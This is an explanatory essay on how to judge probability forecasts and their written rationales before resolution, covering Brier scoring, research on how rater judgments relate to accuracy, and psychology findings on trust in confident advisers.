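# Grading forecasts before the outcome is known: persuasive rationales and accurate probabilities

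## What an interim forecast grade is and what it can be based on

A forecast puts a probability on an event that has not happened yet. For example, an analyst might say there is a 65% chance that a parliament will pass a bill by June, usually with a few lines explaining why. Anyone can score the 65% against what happened once June is over, but people who need to know before then whether the forecast is any good have to judge it in some other way. An interim grade is a grade that a person or an AI model, the grader, gives to a forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

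Before the outcome is known, a forecast's explanation is easier to judge than its probability. Most readers can tell whether an argument is clear, detailed and confident. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, point out that an argument can have these qualities without being accurate, and that in most fields nobody can check its accuracy because there is no clear truth to check against. So an interim grade can reward good writing when the person who asked for it wanted a good probability.

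### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has four parts: a question, a resolution rule, a rationale and a probability. All four appear in the instructions that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives to its own AI forecasting programs ("bots"). One question from the platform's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. The resolution rule defines in detail what will count as a yes. The bot then has to write a rationale that covers the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and give the probability on the last line. Resolution is when the outcome is settled under the rule and the forecast can be scored.

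The resolution rule determines whether a forecast will ever get a score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a question about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. An AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch was asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7% and gave four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of vaccine work have failed; the project has a tight timetable and probably too little money; few people will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness; and the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall of 50% would be hard to demonstrate. The last reason concerns the resolution rule, and it makes a "no" more likely even if colds do fall by half. A donor has to decide now whether to believe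 the 7%, about fourteen years before anyone can score it.

Not every forecaster writes a rationale. The ACE tournament, a geopolitical forecasting contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, encouraged explanations but didn't require them. Karvetski and colleagues report that the winning team wrote 424,764 rationales on 498 questions. Most of what researchers know about rated rationales comes from this collection.

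### Who needs a grade before resolution

People who train AI forecasters need feedback, but outcomes are slow to arrive. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, developers wait 50 days for a new system to get a place on the main leaderboard and typically about ten for a preliminary one. They can shorten the wait by giving a model snapshots of old data and having it forecast events that are already over. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) describes start-ups rerunning the same past questions as often as they like. This method works only if the model did not learn the answers in training, and it gives no feedback on a question about 2040.

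Buyers of advice need a grade because they have to act before the outcome is known. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* names hedge funds as the quickest customers, and reports that the start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation and has also worked for the British government. Cheap forecasts make the problem more common. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A buyer who can afford a dozen forecasts on one question has to choose between them or combine them without knowing the outcome.

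Buyers also want the reasons for their own sake. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that a probability alone is of little use to someone making a decision, who needs to understand why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. This is a fair point, so removing the rationale can't solve the grading problem.

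A grader could in principle estimate their own probability and compare it with the forecast, but today's AI forecasters are hard to check this way. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

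Tournament organisers also need interim grades when their questions run for decades. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The long-term questions can still only be given interim grades.

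Some forecasts never resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, there is nothing to score, which is why prediction markets refund the bets. Causal questions are even harder to score. Nobody can ever observe whether a Democratic victory *made* the economy worse, because that would require seeing the same year with the other party in power. These questions matter most for policy, and many of them will only ever receive an interim grade.

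### The Brier score, calibration and honest reporting

To say what an interim grade gets wrong, one needs a standard of what is right. The usual standard for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question always scores 0.25.

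Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good forecasters are therefore sometimes wrong, and at a predictable rate. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, "a 95% prediction should be wrong 5% of the time." Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single one, so a grader with one unresolved forecast cannot measure it.

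Calibration matters because people act on the probabilities forecasters give. In *Introducing FORECAST*, which presents a benchmark for language models, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) argue that complete certainty about the future is unjustified even when the prediction comes true. They add that overconfident errors are harmful and that too little confidence in correct forecasts reduces trust.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose half of a hundred questions will turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives fifty of them 90% and the other fifty 10%, and the events happen at those rates. She is just as well calibrated, but her average score is 0.09 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability. Superforecasters also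 excel at telling events apart in this way. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

It has another property that matters here: a forecaster who wants a good score should report exactly what she believes. Rules of this kind are called proper scoring rules. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Say the forecaster believes that the event has probability *p*, and reports *q*. By her own lights she will score (1 − *q*)² with probability *p*, and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected score is

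*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (*q* − *p*)² is how much her expected score rises when she reports *q* instead of her belief *p*. It is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

This proof depends on the squaring. If a tournament instead used the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believes 65% and reports 65% would expect a distance of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. If she reported 100%, she would expect only 0.35, so she would do best to exaggerate all the way to certainty. An interim grade may not be proper either. If a grader gives better marks to confident-sounding forecasts, a forecaster who believes 65% does best to write 90%.

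### Two advisers

Suppose an event has a true chance of 65%, meaning that, given everything anyone could know today, events like it happen 65 times in 100. Adviser A says 90% and tells a vivid, confident story about how the event will come about. Adviser B says 65% and explains, with many hedges, that the event is more likely than not but could fail to happen in two or three ways. The client has to decide whom to trust before the outcome is known.

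| | Chance | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 65% | 0.01 | 0.1225 | A, by 0.1125 |
| The event does not happen | 35% | 0.81 | 0.4225 | B, by 0.3875 |
| Expected score | | 0.29 | 0.2275 | B, by 0.0625 |

B is the better forecaster. The gap of 0.0625 between the expected scores is (0.90 − 0.65)², the penalty for misreporting derived in the proof above, and it is the same whether A exaggerated on purpose or believed the 90%. B's expected score of 0.2275 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%, but no adviser can expect to do better on this event, because its outcome depends partly on chance.

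But A gets the better score 65% of the time, whenever the event happens. A client who compares the two after the outcome will therefore most likely think B was timid and A prescient. A still does worse on average, because its score is 0.3875 worse than B's when the event fails to happen and only 0.1125 better when it happens. A single outcome usually won't reveal this, so it takes a series of resolved questions to tell the two advisers apart with any confidence.

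In real tournaments, forecasters can also win more often without scoring much better on average. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the professional forecasters outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average scores over 99 questions were close. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Metaculus uses its own scoring rule, so these points are not Brier scores.

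For this reason, researchers distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Forecast-level accuracy is how well a single forecast scored. Karvetski and colleagues measure it by taking the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people, computing its Brier score, and subtracting the forecaster's own Brier score. A positive result means that the forecaster scored better than that median. If the median were B's 65%, A would get +0.1125 if the event happened and −0.3875 if it did not. The subtraction adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but it does not remove the effect of luck.

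Forecaster-level accuracy is a person's average score over many questions, which lets much of the luck cancel out. For comparisons at this level, Karvetski and colleagues kept only people who had forecast at least ten questions in a season, with a written rationale for each. An interim grade of one forecast and an interim grade of the forecaster are therefore predictions of different things, and the outcome of a single question is a very noisy check on either.

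### What a grader can judge

Before resolution a grader has only three things to go on: the probability, the rationale, and the two together.

A grader can learn little from a probability without something to compare it with. One option is a reference forecast, such as a market price or a crowd median, which stands in for the missing outcome. If a market with many well-informed traders put the event at 66%, A would need a special reason for saying 90%. The grader can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. An event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December, and the probabilities of yes and no must add up to 100%. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly, and these checks catch such errors, but A and B would both pass them.

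A grader should not assume that a stated probability is correct when estimating a forecast's score. Suppose adviser A says 90%, adviser B says 65%, and the true probability is 65%. If the grader assumes each adviser is right, A's expected Brier score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and B's is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Lower scores are better, so A looks more than twice as good as B. But at the true probability of 65%, A's expected score is 0.29, which is worse than B's.

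The rationale offers more to examine. A grader can check its facts today, such as the colds forecast's claim that germicidal ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections in a 2025 trial. The grader can also assess the forecaster's reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues drew up sixty patterns to look for, called Explanation Quality Markers, and had a language model score each one on a three-point scale. One pattern covers whether the forecaster used past cases to derive a base rate, meaning how often events of this type have happened. Others cover whether the forecaster reduced a complicated situation to a single cause, studied the resolution criteria closely, or weighed the credibility of sources.

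A grader can use all of this to judge whether somebody did the work, but it isn't enough to determine the right probability. A reader could accept all four points about the common cold and still arrive at 3%, or at 15%. Similarly, A's story can be true in every detail and still omit the two or three ways the event could fail to happen, and a grader who does not know the subject may never notice the omission.

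A grader can check whether the probability follows from the rationale. The sixty markers include a pair for this, one for forecasts that align with their rationales and one for forecasts that do not. The check is good at catching slips. A forecaster may argue at length that a treaty will fail and then enter 85% for its success, having misread the question as being about failure. Or a rationale may list five independent steps, each 80% likely and all necessary, and end with a probability of 70%, when the correct product is about 33%.

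However, this check doesn't distinguish between the two advisers. Both stories fit their numbers, A's confident one at 90% and B's hedged one at 65%, so a grader who marks only for coherence will give both full marks. To find fault with A, the grader has to judge whether the evidence in the story is strong enough for 90%, which means estimating how likely the event is and therefore making a forecast too.

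## What raters reward in a rationale: evidence from forecasting tournaments

A grader who doesn't want to make their own forecast has to judge a rationale by how it reads. The ACE tournament provides a good record of how people do this. In its fourth and last season, forecasters read other forecasters' explanations, rated each one from 1 to 5, and could then change their own forecasts. The questions have since resolved, so researchers can compare the ratings with the outcomes.

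### Tips and what readers did with them

Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, used two forecasting platforms that the tournament team ran side by side. On one, forecasters answered the prompt "Why did you answer the way you did?" and could flag their answer as potentially useful to others. The other displayed the flagged answers as "tips". In one tip, the writer expected some foreign ministers to meet and say only that they hoped for a summit at an appropriate time. The writer cited cautious language on a Chinese news site and added that, if the forecast was wrong, there would be time to repair the damage before any summit.

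Readers knew nothing about the author of a tip, so reputation could not affect their marks. A link took them straight from the tip to the form for changing their forecast, so a change was more likely to come from the tip, although nobody could control what readers looked at in other browser tabs.

Schwartz and colleagues measured each tip's rating by readers, its influence (how often readers changed their forecasts after reading it), and its benefit (whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate on average). They recorded benefit only as better or worse, because the size of a change in accuracy also depended on the reader's skill and on how long the question still had to run. They kept 8,498 tips with at least ten words and three ratings. Of these, 4,317 had led at least one reader to change a forecast and so had a benefit score.

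Ratings and influence had a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the tips that people rated highly were often the ones that changed their forecasts. But the correlation between ratings and benefit was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between influence and benefit was only 0.06, so tips that changed many forecasts were hardly more likely to improve them.

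The researchers also tried to predict all three measures from the text of the tips. They first used length alone, taking the square root of the word count so that each extra word counts for less in a long tip. They then built a statistical model from the words and phrases in each tip, its parts of speech and the topics of its nouns. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values for tips that they had not used to fit the model.

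| Predictor | Rating | Influence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Words, parts of speech and topics | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The length of a rationale alone accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings (0.59² ≈ 0.35) but almost none of the variation in benefit. A standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, had a correlation of 0.23 with ratings but did not improve the prediction after accounting for the rationale's length.

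A tip's benefit is somewhat predictable from its wording, so unpredictability doesn't fully excuse raters for missing it. Many benefit scores rest on a single reader changing a single forecast, so Schwartz's team tested their predictions of benefit on 500 tips that had each produced more than three changes. The text model reached 0.21 on these tips, while length gave no clue to which ones helped more. The correlation of 0.01 between ratings and benefit comes from the full, noisier set of tips, so the real link may be somewhat stronger.

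Recording benefit only as better or worse can also give a good score to a tip that makes readers overconfident. Suppose a reader already gives the two advisers' event its true chance of 65%. She reads adviser A's confident story and moves to 90%, which worsens her expected Brier score. But the event happens 65% of the time, and each time it does, her change counts as an improvement. We therefore can't tell from the correlation of 0.01 whether highly rated tips made readers overconfident.

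### Wording that raters overvalued

Readers liked longer tips, and they also liked tips that looked well documented. Among tips of similar length, Schwartz and colleagues found that high ratings and high influence both correlated with the words "news" and "article", links to Reuters, numbers, quotation marks, parentheses, line breaks and past-tense verbs.

Tips that improved forecasts instead contained more words such as "no" and "unlikely", more adverbs, and more conjunctions such as "though", "since" and "whereas", which attach a reason or a reservation to a claim. When the researchers compared ratings directly with how much the tips helped, they found that raters overvalued news articles, quotations, numbers, parentheses and accounts of past events. Tips full of months and years also led readers to change their forecasts but did not make those forecasts more accurate.

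A plausible explanation is that a news report establishes what has already happened, so a reader can check it and be impressed without learning much about what will happen by the question's deadline. The result for "no" and "unlikely" needs more caution. If most of the questions resolved as no, any tip that pushed readers towards no would have helped them, however poor its reasoning.

In their summary, Schwartz and colleagues highlight a bias towards comments about business dealings and material things, which they say were no more useful objectively. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from comparing highly rated tips with influential ones. Words about energy, such as "oil", "prices" and "production", also distinguished the highly rated tips in that comparison. The researchers count influence as an objective measure of usefulness because it records what readers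 did. But a tip can change a reader's mind without helping, and the correlation between influence and benefit was only 0.06. Only the comparison with benefit, which found the bias towards news, quotations and numbers, is evidence about accuracy.

### Ratings and the accuracy of the writer's own forecast

Benefit describes a tip's effect on its readers, but a client evaluating a forecast wants to know whether the writer's own probability is accurate. Karvetski and colleagues addressed this question in the third of their four studies. They used ratings from the same system of tips, so their data almost certainly overlap with those of Schwartz's team, and the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

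The raters were well placed to judge because they had already forecast the same questions and had a rubric, a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW that the tournament's winning team used to train forecasters. It covers habits such as comparing the situation with similar past cases, using statistical models, identifying the key players and their incentives, and allowing for unlikely events. The lowest mark was for a useless rationale that made no use of the checklist, and the highest was for an extremely useful one that used it very well. Nobody asked the raters to predict how accurate the forecasts would be, but anyone who uses their marks to choose between forecasts is treating those marks as predictions of accuracy.

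The sample contained 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 yes-or-no questions. The rationales averaged 133 words, more than twice the average of 60 in the study's main tournament sample. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate relative to the crowd, averaging −0.06 against −0.04 in the main sample. The rationales had been selected as comments worth sharing, and this selection yielded longer comments but not better forecasts.

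Average ratings correlated only weakly (0.07) with forecast-level accuracy. The researchers sorted the rationales by rating into nine groups of equal size. Within the lowest three groups, accuracy relative to the crowd improved from −0.10 to −0.05 as ratings rose. It did not improve within the middle three or the top three. A very low rating was therefore weak evidence of a less accurate forecast, but an excellent rating did not indicate a more accurate forecast than a good one.

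Ratings tracked accuracy much better when averaged for each forecaster. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, a person's average rating correlated at 0.40 with their accuracy over the season. But among the top third of forecasters, accuracy seemed to fall as ratings rose, though with so few people this could be chance (p = 0.094).

For comparison, the researchers combined the Explanation Quality Markers scored by a language model into a single EQM score, using weights fitted to accuracy in the first three seasons. This score correlated with forecast-level accuracy at 0.23, three times as strongly as the human ratings did. Its correlation with forecaster-level accuracy was 0.50, which was 0.10 higher than that of the human ratings, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.097). The evidence for a difference is stronger when the sample includes everyone with at least five rated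 rationales, with correlations of 0.48 for the EQM score and 0.36 for the human ratings (p = 0.028).

### Length, facts and extreme confidence

Ratings were far easier to predict than accuracy. A model that used only the markers and the length of the rationale predicted average ratings with a correlation of 0.74. The best single predictors were a marker called Fact Based, for rationales that consist mostly of verifiable statements, at 0.64, and the square root of word count, at 0.62. Length had a correlation of −0.03 with accuracy in the same sample, and within 0.01 of zero in the 55,463 forecasts of the main sample.

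Raters mostly favored the features associated with accurate forecasts. They gave higher marks to concrete detail and attention to the time remaining, and lower marks to gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided evidence. Each of these features correlated with accuracy in the same direction as it did with ratings. Across all the features, the correlations with ratings and the correlations with accuracy were themselves correlated at 0.45.

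The raters went wrong in how much each feature counted. Karvetski and colleagues fitted two regressions with the same predictors, fifty markers plus length. One predicted ratings and the other predicted accuracy, so the weights show how much each feature contributes when the others are equal. The two sets of weights had almost nothing in common, with a correlation of 0.06. Three features stand out:

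| Feature of the rationale | Weight in predicting ratings | Weight in predicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Largest of all, positive | Small, negative |
| Fact Based | Large, positive | Little |
| Extreme Confidence | Almost none | Largest of all, negative |

The Extreme Confidence marker applies when a forecaster writes that something "will" or "will not" happen, or treats the outcome as nearly certain. It was the most useful warning sign in the regression for accuracy, but raters did not act on it. Fact-based rationales accompanied better forecasts, but they also tended to have other good features, and facts added little once the regression accounted for those. The researchers warn against concluding from this that factual reasoning is unimportant.

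Raters have some reason to reward length, because people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat better forecasters. In the main sample, length correlated at 0.24 with forecaster-level accuracy. A long rationale is a sign of a diligent forecaster, but it doesn't show which of that person's forecasts to trust. A client can reasonably give some credit for thoroughness when hiring an adviser for the next five years, but should give hardly any when choosing between two forecasts of the same event. The link between length and skill may also explain part of the 0.40 correlation between ratings and accuracy at the forecaster level.

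Individual raters often disagreed, so whether a rationale gets a good mark depends a lot on who reads it. Among 850 pairs of raters who had marked at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the five marks to two (3 or below, and above 3), the pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.12.

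This disagreement cannot explain the weak link with accuracy, though, because the analysis used average ratings and each rationale had about eleven of them. Two raters' marks correlated at 0.33 on average. If *r* is that correlation and *k* is the number of raters, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (11 × 0.33) / (1 + 10 × 0.33) ≈ 0.84

An average of eleven marks is therefore quite stable, and correcting for the remaining disagreement would only raise the 0.07 to about 0.08. As a group, the raters were consistent about what makes a good rationale.

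### How much of the weak correlation is noise

A correlation of 0.07 is less of a failure than it sounds, because a single outcome depends so much on luck that even a perfect grader could not get close to 1. The example of the two advisers shows how low the highest possible correlation may be. Suppose that every event has a true chance of 65%, and the crowd median is also 65%. Half of the forecasts come from A, who always says 90%, and half from B, who always says 65%. A perfect grader gives B the higher mark every time.

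B always matches the crowd, so B's forecast-level accuracy is always 0, while A's averages −0.0625 with a standard deviation *s* of about 0.24. Write *d* for the average gap of 0.0625 between the advisers, and *n* for the number of independent questions over which the grader averages each adviser's accuracy. The correlation between the perfect grader's marks and accuracy is then

(*d*/2) / √((*d*/2)² + *s*²/(2*n*))

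This comes to 0.18 with one question at a time, 0.51 with ten questions per adviser, and 0.88 with a hundred. The grader is equally good in all three cases, and only the amount of luck in the accuracy measure changes.

The real tournament had a mixture of questions and forecasters, so the example's 0.18 is not an estimate of its ceiling. The example does show why ratings could correlate at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.40 with the accuracy of forecasters. Averaging over many questions raises the correlation by itself, so the raters need not have been better at judging people than at judging forecasts. The 0.07 is weak but not worthless, because even the best guide to a forecaster's accuracy over the next season, their accuracy in the previous one, predicts single forecasts poorly. In a related comparison by Karvetski and colleagues, it correlated at only 0.13 with the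 accuracy of single forecasts.

Noise can't explain all of these results. The researchers tested human ratings and EQM scores on the same outcomes, so noise lowers both correlations and doesn't explain why one reached 0.23 and the other 0.07. It also doesn't affect the correlation of 0.62 between length and ratings, which doesn't involve outcomes. Noise would shrink a real link between length and accuracy, but a link of any practical size should still have been visible in 55,463 forecasts.

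### A better result for human raters

The fourth study by Karvetski and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. It uses data from the Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics experiment on how discussion in teams affects forecasts. Before any discussion, 3,143 people answered 24 questions about quantities by giving the values that they thought the result had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Participants later rated each other's rationales from 1 to 5 for how helpful they were in updating their own forecasts. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The analysis covers 42,809 rationales with at least ten words and three ratings, and measures accuracy by each forecast's rank among all forecasts on the same question.

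| | ACE: human ratings | ACE: EQM score | Team Dynamics: human ratings | Team Dynamics: EQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with forecast-level accuracy | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with forecaster-level accuracy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the EQM score did. The margin was small but, given the sample size, very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). In ACE, the ratings had only distinguished the worst forecasts from the rest, but in Team Dynamics accuracy also rose with ratings in the middle and top thirds. The EQM score was still clearly better at predicting the accuracy of individual forecasters.

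So human ratings of rationales are not always nearly useless. It is unclear why they did so much better here, because the two settings differed in several ways at once. Team Dynamics participants rated how much a rationale helped them with their own forecast, while ACE raters had to consider a training checklist, and the simpler question may produce better ratings. Ranking forecasts also limits the effect of a few very large errors, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. The EQM score was at a disadvantage because the researchers reused its weights from ACE without refitting them.

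Raters in Team Dynamics also favored longer rationales. The square root of word count correlated with their ratings at 0.53, more strongly than any of the sixty markers, and predictions from a model fitted to the ACE ratings correlated with the new ratings at 0.54. However, Karvetski and colleagues don't report how length related to accuracy in this experiment, so the evidence that raters overvalue length comes only from ACE. If the people who wrote more in Team Dynamics had also done more research on the questions, the raters may have been right to reward them.

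### Human raters and the language model had different information

The comparison between 0.07 and 0.23 in ACE is seriously flawed because human raters saw only the rationale, while the language model also received the question, the resolution rule, the date *and the probability*. In the published example prompt, a forecaster writing on 20 December gives a 2% chance that talks with North Korea will resume before 1 January 2014, and explains that time is running out. A human rater would have seen the remark about time but not the 2%.

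Having the probability gives the model a large advantage, because forecast-level accuracy is calculated from it. A forecaster who says 98% when the crowd says 60% will score very badly if the event doesn't happen, and a model given the 98% can score the rationale as extremely confident even if its tone is mild. The model could also check whether the probability fitted the rationale, which a rater who sees only the text cannot do. The marker for this fit had the largest positive weight in the EQM score for single forecasts in the main sample. None of the six prompt variations the researchers tested removed the probability, so it is unknown how much of the 0.23 would remain without it.

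The human raters saw only part of the forecast, while the model's score used all of it. The score's weights also came from the outcomes of three earlier seasons, whereas the raters relied on a checklist and their own judgment. The ACE result therefore does not establish that a language model judges rationales better than people do.

In Team Dynamics the information may have been more equal. Karvetski and colleagues do not say whether participants saw the numbers when they rated the rationales. Even if they did not, people explaining a forecast of a quantity often mention the figure they expect, so raters may have had a fair idea of it. This could be one reason human ratings did better there, but settling the question would require an experiment that shows the numbers to some raters and hides them from others.

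The missing probability also limits what we can learn about confidence from the ACE data. A rater who read "this bill will pass" could not tell whether the writer had entered 75% or 99%, and only the second would deserve a heavy penalty. Strong language is also not always a mistake. A neighbouring marker, for rationales that call an outcome inevitable or impossible, had a positive weight for accuracy, perhaps because some outcomes are close to impossible, such as reviving stalled talks in eleven days.

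The ACE ratings show that raters failed to penalise extreme confidence, but not that they liked it. If advisers A and B had written tips of the same length with the same number of facts, A's certainty probably wouldn't have affected A's marks. A would have needed to tell a longer story to win. To find out whether people prefer the confident adviser, researchers would have to show them both the words and the probability, and vary only the confidence.

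## How confidence and a good story affect trust in a forecaster

In similar experiments, psychologists show people two advisers, or two versions of the same advice, vary how confident the advice sounds, and ask whom they trust. People sometimes prefer an overconfident adviser and sometimes one who admits uncertainty, depending mostly on what the researchers varied and whether people knew how accurate the adviser had been.

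### Preference for the more extreme adviser

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports the experiments closest to the choice between advisers A and B. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme adviser was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's press release about the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser. The two advisers had judged 24 stocks and been right about the same number.

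An adviser counts as right here if the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Suppose A gives every one of the 24 stocks a 90% chance of rising, B gives every one 65%, and 16 of them rise. Both advisers were right 16 times, but A's average Brier score is worse, at 0.277 against B's 0.223. Someone who only counts correct calls will miss A's overconfidence and may well choose A for sounding surer.

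Price and Stone explain the preference with a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made.

Trusting a more confident adviser is often reasonable. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that confidence often went together with accuracy in earlier studies where advisers expressed their natural level of confidence. It is unreliable as a guide when an adviser can sound more confident without knowing more, which is easy while nobody can check the forecast.

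The students knew more than most interim graders because they had some information about the advisers' past accuracy. Sah and colleagues suspect that this information took too much effort to use. If so, people can prefer the extreme adviser even when they have some evidence against that choice.

It is unclear whether more thoughtful judges resist the heuristic. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy demanding thinking seemed to like the extreme adviser more. But according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Both results could be true, because people who enjoy hard thinking don't necessarily stop to question a first impression.

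The same research found that people also take variation in an adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise, so an adviser can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. Treating variation as a sign of expertise is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones will give a wide range of probabilities. But a forecaster can also produce a wide range by guessing.

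### High numbers and competition for clients

A forecast can seem more trustworthy just because it gives a high probability. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince found that people trusted a 70% forecast more than a 30% forecast. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) explains that people focused on the event named in the forecast, such as Team A winning a basketball game, and thought less about Team B winning.

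If there are no draws, a 30% chance that Team A wins is a 70% chance that Team B wins, so the two forecasts are equally confident. If both are calibrated, they also have the same expected Brier score of 0.21. But an interim grade could depend on whether a question is worded as parliament passing a bill or failing to pass it. An organiser can check for this by giving half the graders the reversed question, with the probability reversed to match.

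Advisers have a reason to exploit these preferences when they compete for clients. In Radzevick and Moore's experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), advisers tried to sell their advice to other participants. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even in a study where some advisers were better than others.

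Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes what appears to be one of these experiments. Participants guessed people's weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers responded by giving more and more precise answers. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. When buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice, the trend toward more precise answers disappeared.

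Some people may also choose A knowing that A is overconfident, because they want a forecast with a good chance of being almost exactly right. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that people often prefer predictions with a better chance of a perfect result, even at a greater risk of large errors. If this preference extends to probabilities, A would appeal to them because A gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01 whenever the event happens.

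### People do not dislike uncertain advice

The main evidence on the other side comes from Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports eleven studies with 4,806 participants. The researchers distinguished how confident the adviser is from how certain the advice is, which people easily confuse. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win" is unsure, whereas one who says "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" may be quite sure of the 57%, even though the game is uncertain.

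In most of the studies, participants predicted basketball or baseball games that teams would play later that day. They received advice based on betting markets, so it was always good, and rated its quality before anyone knew the result. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results for each wording:

| Wording of the advice | How participants rated it |
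|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same as "The Cubs will win" |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am not sure, but…" | Worse than the same advice without these words |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better than the same advice without these words |

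In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers, and more than four in five preferred the one who gave an approximate chance to the one who made a flat prediction. When the second adviser gave the approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second adviser. When the researchers swapped the two kinds of advice, only 16.2% did.

These results don't contradict Price and Stone's, because Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction, while Price and Stone compared a moderate probability with an extreme one. Adviser A's 90% is also a probability, so the preference for probabilities gives B no advantage. One of the 2018 studies suggests that A would benefit more, since people's preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher.

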